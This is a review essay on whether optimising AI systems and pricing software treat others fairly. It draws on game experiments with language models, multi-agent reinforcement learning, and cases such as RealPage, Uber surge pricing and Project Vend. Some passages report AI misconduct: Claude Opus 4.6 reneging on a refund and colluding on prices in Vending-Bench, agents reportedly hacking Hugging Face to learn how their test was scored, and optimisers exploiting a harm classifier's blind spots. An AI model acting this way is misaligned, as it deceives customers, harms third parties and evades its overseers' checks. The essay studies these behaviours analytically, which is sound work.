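A game with a known last round can show whether a player keeps cooperating after it stops benefiting from doing so. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time on average, compared with 43% to 57% for three older models without built-in reasoning, so the newer models were no less cooperative overall. They were very selective,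 cooperating in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

In the last round, a player who defects against a cooperating partner earns 7 points instead of 5, and the partner can no longer respond. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if the partner had a bad one. In the previous 19 rounds, GPT-5.2's cooperation would have been hard to tell from Claude's. In the last round, Claude gave up points for a partner who could not have forced it to. This fits the definition of mercy, but it might equally come from habit or from a rule about returning favours.

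De Melo and colleagues also tried a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models still defected about 40% of the time, sometimes to match a partner they predicted would compete. The newer ones always cooperated. Evaluating the payoffs more accurately made the models kinder because the kind move in this game was also the self-interested one.

### Is more reasoning the same as stronger optimisation?

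GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, since OpenAI trained them differently. De Melo and colleagues note that the two generations of models they compared also differ in training data, size and safety training. Comparisons within a single model avoid most of this problem.

| Same model, more reasoning | Goal in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from a direct answer to 15 steps | None | Contributes in 33% of trials instead of 96% |
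| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | None | Cooperates in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas instead of 100% |
| o3-mini, from low to high effort | None | Contributes 12.6 tokens out of 20 instead of 9.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off and on | Maximise own points | Nearly always defects in single rounds either way |

The o3-mini results go against the title of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, because the model's average contribution was larger at the high setting. But they are hard to interpret, because that setting had only one run and the model free-rode 30% of the time. Together, the four comparisons show no consistent effect of reasoning on cooperation.

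Cooperation can also collapse without any written reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B played with its reasoning switched off. In one game, its cooperation fell from 87% with no past play visible to 25% with the longest history, though the results varied widely between runs. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, stayed at almost 100% throughout.

A stronger search has almost no advantage in a single prisoner's dilemma, because there are only two moves and one comparison shows which earns more. GPT-4o seems unlikely to have needed 15 steps for that. More likely, the extra steps changed how it interpreted the task. In the repeated game, groups of o1 earned less than a fifth as much as groups of GPT-4o, so if points were the objective, more reasoning made the group worse at achieving it. Li and Shirado hadn't told the models that they would play again, which may explain why o1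 treated each round as if it were the last.

The language-model games are better for testing how a model treats others, but the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues better test the effect of a stronger optimiser, because they keep the objective fixed while the search improves. An experimenter could combine the two by telling a model exactly how much its partner's points count, choosing a game in which the best move is hard to find, and varying only how long the model may reason. De Melo and colleagues recommend part of this design, which is to test one unchanged model across a graded range of reasoning budgets.

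## Experiments that change what a system is told or trained to want

If an optimiser shares only when sharing serves its objective, then changing the objective should change how it treats others, even if its ability stays the same. Researchers have tested this by adding terms to learning agents' rewards, retraining language models on examples of a different goal, and rewriting the models' instructions. These changes usually altered the systems' behaviour, but the resulting goals often differed slightly from the ones the researchers intended.

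### Guilt and envy among apple pickers

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) added the Fehr-Schmidt penalties for inequality to the rewards of agents in simple video games. Five agents moved around a grid and earned a reward of 1 for each apple they collected. They could also fine one another, which took 50 from the target and 1 from the agent that fined it.

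In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the river that waters them. An agent that cleans gives up apples, and the others pick the ones that grow as a result. In the other game, Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone leaves some.

Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves did badly as a group in both games. With a guilt term, which penalises an agent for being ahead of the others, groups of five collected far more apples in Cleanup, and two of the agents regularly cleared large amounts of waste. The game and the learning algorithm were unchanged.

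The guilt weight was only 0.05, whereas the formula for dividing water requires a weight above 0.8 before a planner with four others to consider gives any away. The two weights aren't comparable, because Hughes and colleagues based guilt on running totals of recent rewards, and an apple stays in a running total for many steps. If each step kept 95% of the previous total, one apple would count about 20 times, and a weight of 0.05 would act like a weight of 1. Cleaning also creates apples for several others at once, whereas the planner can only hand over water unit by unit. A designer who copied the weight from one setting to the other could get a very different result.

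When the researchers delayed the guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. They concluded that guilt helps partly as an early warning, because the penalty arrives at once while the damage from a neglected river arrives later. Some of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with concern for others.

A simpler game gives better evidence of something like mercy. Two agents were in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send its uncollected apples to the other. The recipient could not reward or punish the giver. Agents without the extra terms behaved selfishly and gained nothing from pressing the button. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often, although it could only lose them apples.

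Envy had mixed effects. In Harvest, one envious agent among the five fined the others for picking too much, which was enough to keep the apples growing, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, where fining an idle agent does little to teach it to clean. In another two-room game, the poorer agent could destroy the richer one's apples, and envious agents did so even though they gained nothing, like the envious planner that spoils the village's spring.

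Agents with the guilt term were also easy to exploit. Groups cooperated in Cleanup only when a large proportion of their members had the term, so one fair agent among four selfish ones would probably have spent its time cleaning for their benefit.

### How many points does good behaviour lose?

In those games, an agent could do little worse than take too many apples. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark released in 2023, offers many more ways to behave badly. It consists of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes, in which a player chooses from a list of actions. Labels record which actions involve killing, deception, stealing and so on. According to *AI Deception* (2023), in the original tests, agents trained only for reward achieved the most goals and behaved the worst. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving well.

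In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran their own tests on ten of the games. In the table, 100 is the harm done by an agent that chooses at random.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Harm to other characters' wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 177 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
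| Llama 2 (7B), told the goals | 12.8 | 104 | 98 |
| The same, told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 101 |

Training for points more than doubled the score and raised violations by 62%. The penalty then removed over 90% of those extra violations but only 7% of the points. Most of the violations evidently earned the agent few points, but an agent trained only for points commits them anyway, just as the water planner sends the factory its last unit.

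The penalty relies on a classifier, a network trained to detect harmful actions. Mujtaba and colleagues trained similar classifiers for their own method, and these averaged about 89% accuracy. That is good enough for agents that don't search for the classifier's mistakes. But a stronger optimiser would have a reason to search for harmful actions that the classifier misses, because those would earn points without the penalty.

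Llama 2's clean record isn't reassuring, because it played hardly better than chance, and a player that can't find the profitable crimes will commit few of them whatever its objective.

Mujtaba and colleagues also tried correcting agents after training. They left the points-trained agent unchanged and mixed its preferences among actions with those of a classifier for one kind of harm. With equal weight on each, violations fell to about the random level on average, but the score fell to 15.6. An agent trained with the penalty can learn other routes to points, which may be why it kept so much more of its score. One advantage of correcting an agent afterwards is that people can adjust the correction without retraining. They can also reverse its direction, and the paper reports that the method can undo the effects of ethical training.

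### Two new objectives for GPT-4o

Language models learn habits from human text and feedback, so an experimenter who gives one a new objective has to work against those habits. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first measured these habits in GPT-4o. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. GPT-4o cooperated far more often than people did, and changes in the payoffs hardly affected its behaviour.

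GPT-4o's behaviour also depended on how the instructions were worded. After the other player had defected, it still cooperated 95% of the time with instructions originally written for human players, but 2% of the time with a reworded version.

Lu and colleagues first tried to set the model's goals with prompts. One prompt described the model as purely self-interested, and another said it balanced self-interest against the Kantian principle that we should act only as we could want everyone to act. The model cooperated often under both prompts, but it didn't respond to payoffs as either description implied.

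Retraining worked better. For each objective, the researchers wrote 400 examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, each with a calculation leading to the best strategy. The self-interested objective counts only the player's own expected payoff. The Kantian one is:

U = ½ × (expected payoff against a typical human player) + ½ × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

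Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 81, mutual defection gives each 38, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 34. A self-interested player moving second always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. But it cooperates when moving first if it expects second movers to behave as they did in an earlier experiment, where 28% cooperated after cooperation and 11% after defection. At those rates, cooperating first yields an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, while defecting first yields 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7.

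The Kantian player also returns cooperation when it moves second, which lowers its expected payoff against typical people from 51.2 to 49.7, averaged over both roles. But if both players used the same strategy, returning cooperation would give each of them 81 instead of an average of 62. The Kantian total therefore rises from 56.6 to 65.3.

The researchers then tested both versions on the prisoner's dilemma and on two games not used in training. In the trust game, one player can invest money, which grows, and the other then returns part of it or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, the first player offers an equal or an unequal split. The table gives averages over several sets of payoffs.

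| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

GPT-4o still returned cooperation when a prompt called it self-interested, but it stopped after training on 400 examples, a tiny amount compared with the training that produced the habit.

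The new objective didn't carry over well to other games. A self-interested player should keep all the money in the trust game, but the self-interested version returned money 55% of the time. When Lu and colleagues left out cues about the agent's identity, it did so only 9% of the time, a larger difference than one would expect from cues they describe as having limited impact. In the most unequal ultimatum game, it could accept 15 points or refuse and get 10, and it always refused. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no such training, always accepted.

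Another test involved self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the self-interested version rated its willingness to buy one at 87.5 when the scenario had it riding with a coworker and at 20 when it was riding with a relative. The 400 examples dealt only with points in a two-player game, so the model apparently combined them with an idea of self-interest from human writing, in which people look after their families.

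### The most cooperative model charged customers the most

Lu and colleagues also had pairs of models sell competing products for 300 rounds, and repeated this three times. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, given the other's price, both charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.93. At that price, the sellers' combined profit would rise from 44.6 to 67.5, and by the demand formula, the number of buyers per 100 customers would fall from about 94 to 73.

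One prompt emphasised long-run profit, which tends to encourage sellers to keep prices high. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Both sellers | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

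Untuned GPT-4o had almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it charged the highest prices under both prompts. With the long-run profit prompt, its price was about four fifths of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The model may have been treating the other player well in both games. Two sellers who avoid undercutting each other are cooperating, but their cooperation raises prices for customers, and the prisoner's dilemma has no such third party.

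Lu and colleagues' formula predicts that Kantian sellers will charge more than self-interested ones, although they call the Kantian version's low prices consistent with Kantian preferences. A Kantian seller gives half its weight to what it would earn if both sellers charged the same price, and that amount is highest at the monopoly price. In a single round, two such sellers would settle at about 1.71, well above the 1.47 predicted for self-interested sellers. The retrained models differed in the opposite direction, so the Kantian version can't simply have been applying the formula to prices. Its low prices look like concern for customers, and perhaps the training made it act more like an ethical business in some general way, though three runs are too few to say much.

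The formula covers only the players, so it leaves out customers, just as a fairness term leaves out a village that nobody included in the comparison. An objective that universalised over everyone affected would include both.

### Generosity with imaginary money

Lu and colleagues fitted the Fehr-Schmidt weights to GPT-4o's choices and got a guilt weight of 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. They treat such weights as a summary of the model's behaviour, not as evidence of what it wants. Still, a guilt weight above 0.5 predicts that a player with money to divide will split it equally, and most language models do.

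In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game. They worded the request in ten ways and varied the amount, the currency and the system prompt (the standing instruction a company puts before a user's message). Most models usually gave away half, well above the human average.

Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. The longer system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several companies' models more generous, including DeepSeek's own, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Anthropic's prompt for Claude had no significant effect. Qwen's model, the smallest of the eight, kept more for itself more often than the others.

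DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models stayed close to equal shares throughout, but others were erratic. Gemini tended to give away a larger share when there was more money, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also much more generous when the same currency was called "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". An agent whose objective depended on the amount of money would divide it the same way under either name.

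We can learn little about mercy from these results, because it isn't clear that the models were giving anything up. An imaginary $10 is worth nothing to a model whose objective doesn't include money. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the models may have split the money equally because they had no self-interest, or because they relied on fairness as a safe answer. In that case, the models were answering a question about how people ought to share. We would learn more from an experiment that first trained a model to accumulate money and then let it divide some.

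People may also expect more from a machine than from another person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples in Britain and the United States to rate how appropriate different ways of dividing money were. Participants rated divisions as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a human did, although the most common ratings were the same. They also thought it more acceptable to refuse a machine's offer. A machine that copies ordinary human generosity could therefore seem unfair.

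### Adjusting preferences inside the model

Researchers can also strengthen a particular tendency in a language model without rewriting its prompt or retraining it. They do this by adding suitable values to the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama-3.3-70B in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*.

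The researchers used two methods to decide what to add. The first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features people can interpret, such as one for risk-taking. The researchers looked for features active during a task and turned them up. The second used a probe, which starts from labelled examples of a trait, such as altruistic and selfish replies, and finds the direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of reply.

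Fan and colleagues tested these methods on the ultimatum game, a lottery and two tasks about creativity. Both methods generally changed behaviour more effectively than prompts that only gave the model a personality. Their advantage shrank when the prompts included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. So the tendencies are at least partly accessible in the model's activations, and people who can change those activations can strengthen or weaken them.

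The ultimatum game was an odd choice for measuring altruism. Llama decided whether to accept offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. A selfish player accepts a low offer, but so does an altruist, because the other player also gains. So a change in how often the model accepts doesn't show whether it has become more concerned for others or for itself. A dictator game, in which the model decides how to split the tokens, would have been a better test.

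### When a target pulls the other way

Most of these games let a model be fair without failing at its task. In a business, someone usually gives the model a result to achieve, and treating people decently can make that result harder to achieve. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, studies this with Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on the money it has at the end. In a multi-agent version, several models run competing machines.

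In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. In the multi-agent version of the test, it persuaded competitors to agree on higher prices. Anthropic trains its models to be honest, and the refund was a small amount for a business, so the stated objective seems to have outweighed a trained habit.

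The instruction to do "whatever it takes" makes the episode harder to interpret, because a model that follows instructions might take it to mean that the rules of ordinary business don't apply. The pricing experiment avoids some of this difficulty. Its prompts emphasised long-run profit but didn't tell GPT-4o to break any rule, and prices rose most of the way to the monopoly level.

Two benchmarks from late 2025 test this conflict. *ManagerBench* (2025) evaluates how autonomous language models trade safety against pragmatism, and *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) looks at agents that break constraints to achieve an outcome. To interpret such tests, we need to know whether somebody ordered the violation or only set a target. An agent that falsifies a safety record to reach a delivery target, without being told to falsify it, has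 chosen the means itself rather than obeyed an order.

The difficulty of the target also affects whether an agent cheats. Even an agent that cares only about the target has no need to cheat if honest work is enough to reach it, but cheating becomes the only way to succeed when honest work falls just short. An experimenter could keep the model and the rules the same and raise the target in small steps. The point at which the model began breaking the rules would show how much weight it gave them, at least in that setting.

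Another problem with all these tests is that the model may not treat the situation as real. Lu and colleagues found that models often refused to answer the questions about self-driving cars, so they told the models before asking that the scenarios were hypothetical and harmed nobody. In the prisoner's dilemma, they raised the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000, and GPT-4o still cooperated about 95% of the time when it moved first. It may have been following a firm rule, or it may have treated $5,000 of pretend money as worth no more than 50 cents.

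This uncertainty affects the encouraging results as much as the worrying ones. A model that cheats a simulated customer might pay a real one, just as people who lie in a card game are often honest at work. Likewise, a model that gives away imaginary money might be less generous when the money counts towards its target.

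## Optimising systems in use

Companies already use optimising software to set the prices that tenants, drivers and passengers pay, so the stakes are clearly real. People chose the objectives and kept the profits, however, so we can learn little from these systems about the goals a machine might develop by itself. Most of them also did only one narrow job, which further limits them as evidence. But we can see how people fared when the software optimised a number that left out something that mattered to them.

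| System | What it aimed for | What that left out | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage's rent software, United States | The landlord's revenue | What a rent rise or a move does to the tenant | The landlord's staff |
| Petrol station pricing software, Germany | The station's earnings | What drivers can afford | The station's owner |
| Uber's surge pricing, Sydney | Enough cars for the rides people request | Why people need a ride | Uber's staff |
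| An AI shopkeeper at Anthropic | The shop's profit | The customers' savings | The people running the trial |

### Rent increases without the leasing agent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends daily rents for a landlord's vacant flats. One version, YieldStar, estimates how a price change will affect demand and uses the estimate to raise revenue. In 2022 the American newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of the software, based partly on interviews with people who had built it.

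An early test of the software involved townhouses in Houston owned by Camden Property Trust, a large landlord. Builders had closed the street behind the townhouses, so the leasing staff wanted to lower the rent. The software recommended raising the rent, and the townhouses let for significantly more than the staff had expected.

Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main architects, told ProPublica that leasing agents were often peers of the people they rented to, so they hesitated to raise rents. "We said there's way too much empathy going on here," he said, and he gave this as one reason for moving pricing off-site. The designers knew that leasing agents showed tenants some mercy, and they took pricing decisions away from those agents.

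In 2006, after Camden adopted YieldStar, its tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points and its revenue grew by 7.4%. Its chief executive, Ric Campo, told a trade publication that the net effect of "driving revenue and pushing people out" was $10 million in income. He has since said that the remark sounds awful and doesn't reflect how he sees renters today.

When a tenant leaves, the landlord loses revenue only while the flat stands empty. The tenant has to find another home, pay for the move and perhaps change a child's school, none of which affects the landlord's revenue. The software could therefore give little weight to a departure that was hard on the tenant.

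RealPage's former chief executive described a similar discovery at a company with more than 40,000 flats. The company had aimed to fill 97% or 98% of them in its leading markets. It filled 95% with YieldStar, and its revenue rose by 3% to 4%. If it had been meeting its earlier target, its average rent must have risen by roughly 5% to 7%, while two or three more flats in every hundred stood empty.

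These tenants did not end up with the worst possible outcome, which the theorem about unmentioned attributes would predict for an unrestrained optimiser. They had some protection because they could move out and the landlord needed somebody to pay the rent. Tenants with nowhere else to go had less protection.

Landlords' staff could reject the software's rent recommendations, but former employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. In one building near Dallas, the software recommended such steep increases that leasing almost stopped. The staff objected, and the landlord raised rents more gradually. The override worked, but the reason for it was a shortage of new tenants, which the landlord would have wanted to fix anyway.

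ProPublica also compared two buildings six blocks apart in Seattle. The owner of one had told investors it was introducing YieldStar, and a couple's rent there rose by about $400 a month, or 33%. The manager of the other refused to use such software because she thought it "takes the humanity out of what we do", and a tenant's rent there rose by $50, or 3.9%. She also said low turnover keeps her expenses down, so she may have kept increases small partly because keeping tenants is useful to her. Two buildings can't show how much the software affects rents in general, and Seattle's housing shortage would have pushed rents up even without the software.

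RealPage told ProPublica that its software also lowers rents when demand falls. An indifferent optimiser should do that, and it might cut a rent that a stubborn landlord would have kept high. The US government argued, as part of its case against RealPage, that people had designed the software to be less even-handed about raising and lowering rents than an indifferent optimiser would be.

### What the court case changed

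The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case the following January. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that RealPage's software used private data from competing landlords, such as signed leases and renewal offers, and aligned the landlords' prices. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents. The complaint alleged that the software would not recommend a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling.

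If that is right, single-minded optimisation was only part of what harmed the tenants. A program that only maximised one landlord's revenue would go below the rent floor whenever a lower rent earned more. Somebody had to write the rule that stopped it, and the rule makes sense mainly as a way to keep landlords from undercutting one another. Roper told ProPublica that "idiots undervaluing" their flats cost "the whole system".

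RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May 2026 that a federal judge had approved it. RealPage pays no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), and a lawyer whom RealPage quoted in its announcement denied any wrongdoing. The main terms are these:

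- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- If the software can go above the ceiling by some percentage, it must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage, and each landlord sets that percentage.
- RealPage may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, or reward them for accepting one.
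- A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the whole agreement lasts for seven unless the government ends it sooner.

None of these terms adds tenants' welfare to the software's objective. The software can still look for the rent that earns a landlord the most, but with less information about what other landlords are doing. The settlement relies instead on competition, because a landlord who charges too much should lose tenants to a cheaper building nearby. This helps tenants whose rent is above the competitive level, but not those who can't afford the competitive rent, and a city with too few flats may have many of them.

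The litigation continued after the settlement. In July 2026, the government reached a similar agreement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 flats (U.S. Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026). Several states have told the court that the federal deal doesn't end their own claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies, and a court has also approved settlements in those cases, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). So the renters got some money back through the courts, about four years after the first lawsuits.

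### Margins at German petrol stations

Journalists investigate the software that people complain about, so we can't use cases like RealPage to estimate how often pricing software hurts customers. A study of a whole market is better for that. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined retail petrol in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

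The researchers had no list of the stations that used the pricing software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly in ways that suggest software. Most of those changes came around the time the software became widely available. A station might also have adopted the software because its local market was changing, in which case its margins might have risen anyway. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption decisions made by head offices, which depend less on conditions around any one station.

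Assad and colleagues report in a 2021 version of their study that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors. In their 2020 working paper, they found that in places with exactly two stations, average margins didn't change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did.

If the software had simply judged demand better than a human manager, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. It didn't, so the most likely explanation is that the programs weakened competition, perhaps because each one learned that undercutting its rival only started a price war. The simulated sellers that kept their prices near the monopoly level may have done much the same.

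A 28% rise in the margin raises the price by much less than 28%. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, the rise would add about 2.2 cents a litre, or roughly €1.10 to a 50-litre tank. Few drivers or journalists would notice, but over a whole country it could add up to a lot of money.

It is also hard to say who did anything wrong. ProPublica notes that American prosecutors have traditionally had to show that competitors agreed to tamper with prices. Two stations whose programs separately learn not to undercut each other haven't obviously agreed to anything. The case is clearer if rivals buy their programs from one supplier that coordinates them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article based on the petrol study, also discusses that arrangement. Either way, each station's wish to win customers had protected drivers, and that protection weakened without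 either station's owner becoming greedier.

### Four times the fare during a siege

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people hurried to leave the area, Uber's automatic pricing reportedly raised fares there to four times their earlier level (CNN Money, 2014). In a statement the following week, *An Apology*, Curran (2014) explained that surge pricing starts when people request more rides than the available cars can provide, and encourages more drivers to come.

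The formula may hardly count as an optimiser, since it may have worked more like a thermostat than a search. But it did pursue a number, which was the same whether people were leaving a concert or running from a gunman. Uber could profit from the siege without anyone deciding to, because surge pricing would continue until someone stopped it, and for a while nobody did. In a statement quoted by NDTV (2014), the company said, "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision."

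Uber's defence has some merit. If higher fares brought more cars into the city centre, more people got out, and a normal fare is no use to someone who can't find a car. But higher fares also favoured the passengers who could pay most. Uber could have attracted drivers without this effect by paying them extra and charging passengers the usual fare or nothing.

Within about an hour, the company did something close to that for passengers, offering free rides out of the centre and refunds of up to A$200. The offer followed a furious response on social media, so the company may have been protecting its reputation rather than showing mercy.

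Uber had already announced that it would cap its prices in emergencies, after it was criticised for doubling them during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The Conversation pointed out that Uber didn't apply this policy in Sydney. NDTV describes the cap as an agreement with regulators that covered national emergencies throughout the United States. The cap was a reasonable repair, much like the guaranteed ration for the village, but the pricing formula still took no account of passengers' welfare, so passengers in countries the agreement didn't cover had no protection from it.

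A cap also depends on someone recognising the emergency in time. After an explosion in New York in September 2016, some passengers again complained about surge fares, and Fortune (2016) reported that Uber appeared to be refunding them. Refunds are a poor substitute for a cap because they don't help people who saw the price and decided to walk.

In all three cases, people could overrule the software whenever they chose. A rent program cannot detect that a manager is about to reject its recommendation, let alone do anything about it, so these cases are no guide to systems that can act more widely. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their own test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

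### A shopkeeper that gave money away

One well-known trial, Project Vend, had the opposite result. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. They told the model, in instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, that its task was to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

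The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office's messaging system. The Decoder reported that it sold goods for less than it had paid, handed out discounts and lost money. Customers did very well from this, even though the model was handling real money and its stated objective gave no weight to their savings.

This is good evidence that a system need not follow its stated objective. Developers train models like Claude to be helpful to the person they are talking to, and that training may well have outweighed an instruction to make a profit. The discounts are much weaker evidence of mercy, because the customers were AI company employees who wanted cheaper snacks, not people in distress. Selling below cost may also have been incompetence, as with the planner that seems generous because it tries only one split of the water. Giving discounts to people who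 ask is also unfair to those who pay full price without asking.

In the second phase, the people running the trial gave the shop better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and made a second AI agent its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says the business performed significantly better, though the company still sees a wide gap between a capable system and a completely robust one.

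The fall in discounts is what we would expect if the shop had been generous partly because it was a weak optimiser. It doesn't prove this, because the new chief executive's job was to set business goals, so the shop's working objective may have changed along with its ability. About a fifth of the discounts and half of the giveaways remained after this deliberate attempt to make the shop more businesslike, and the trial doesn't show whether they remained out of kindness or because the shop had not yet learned to keep the money.
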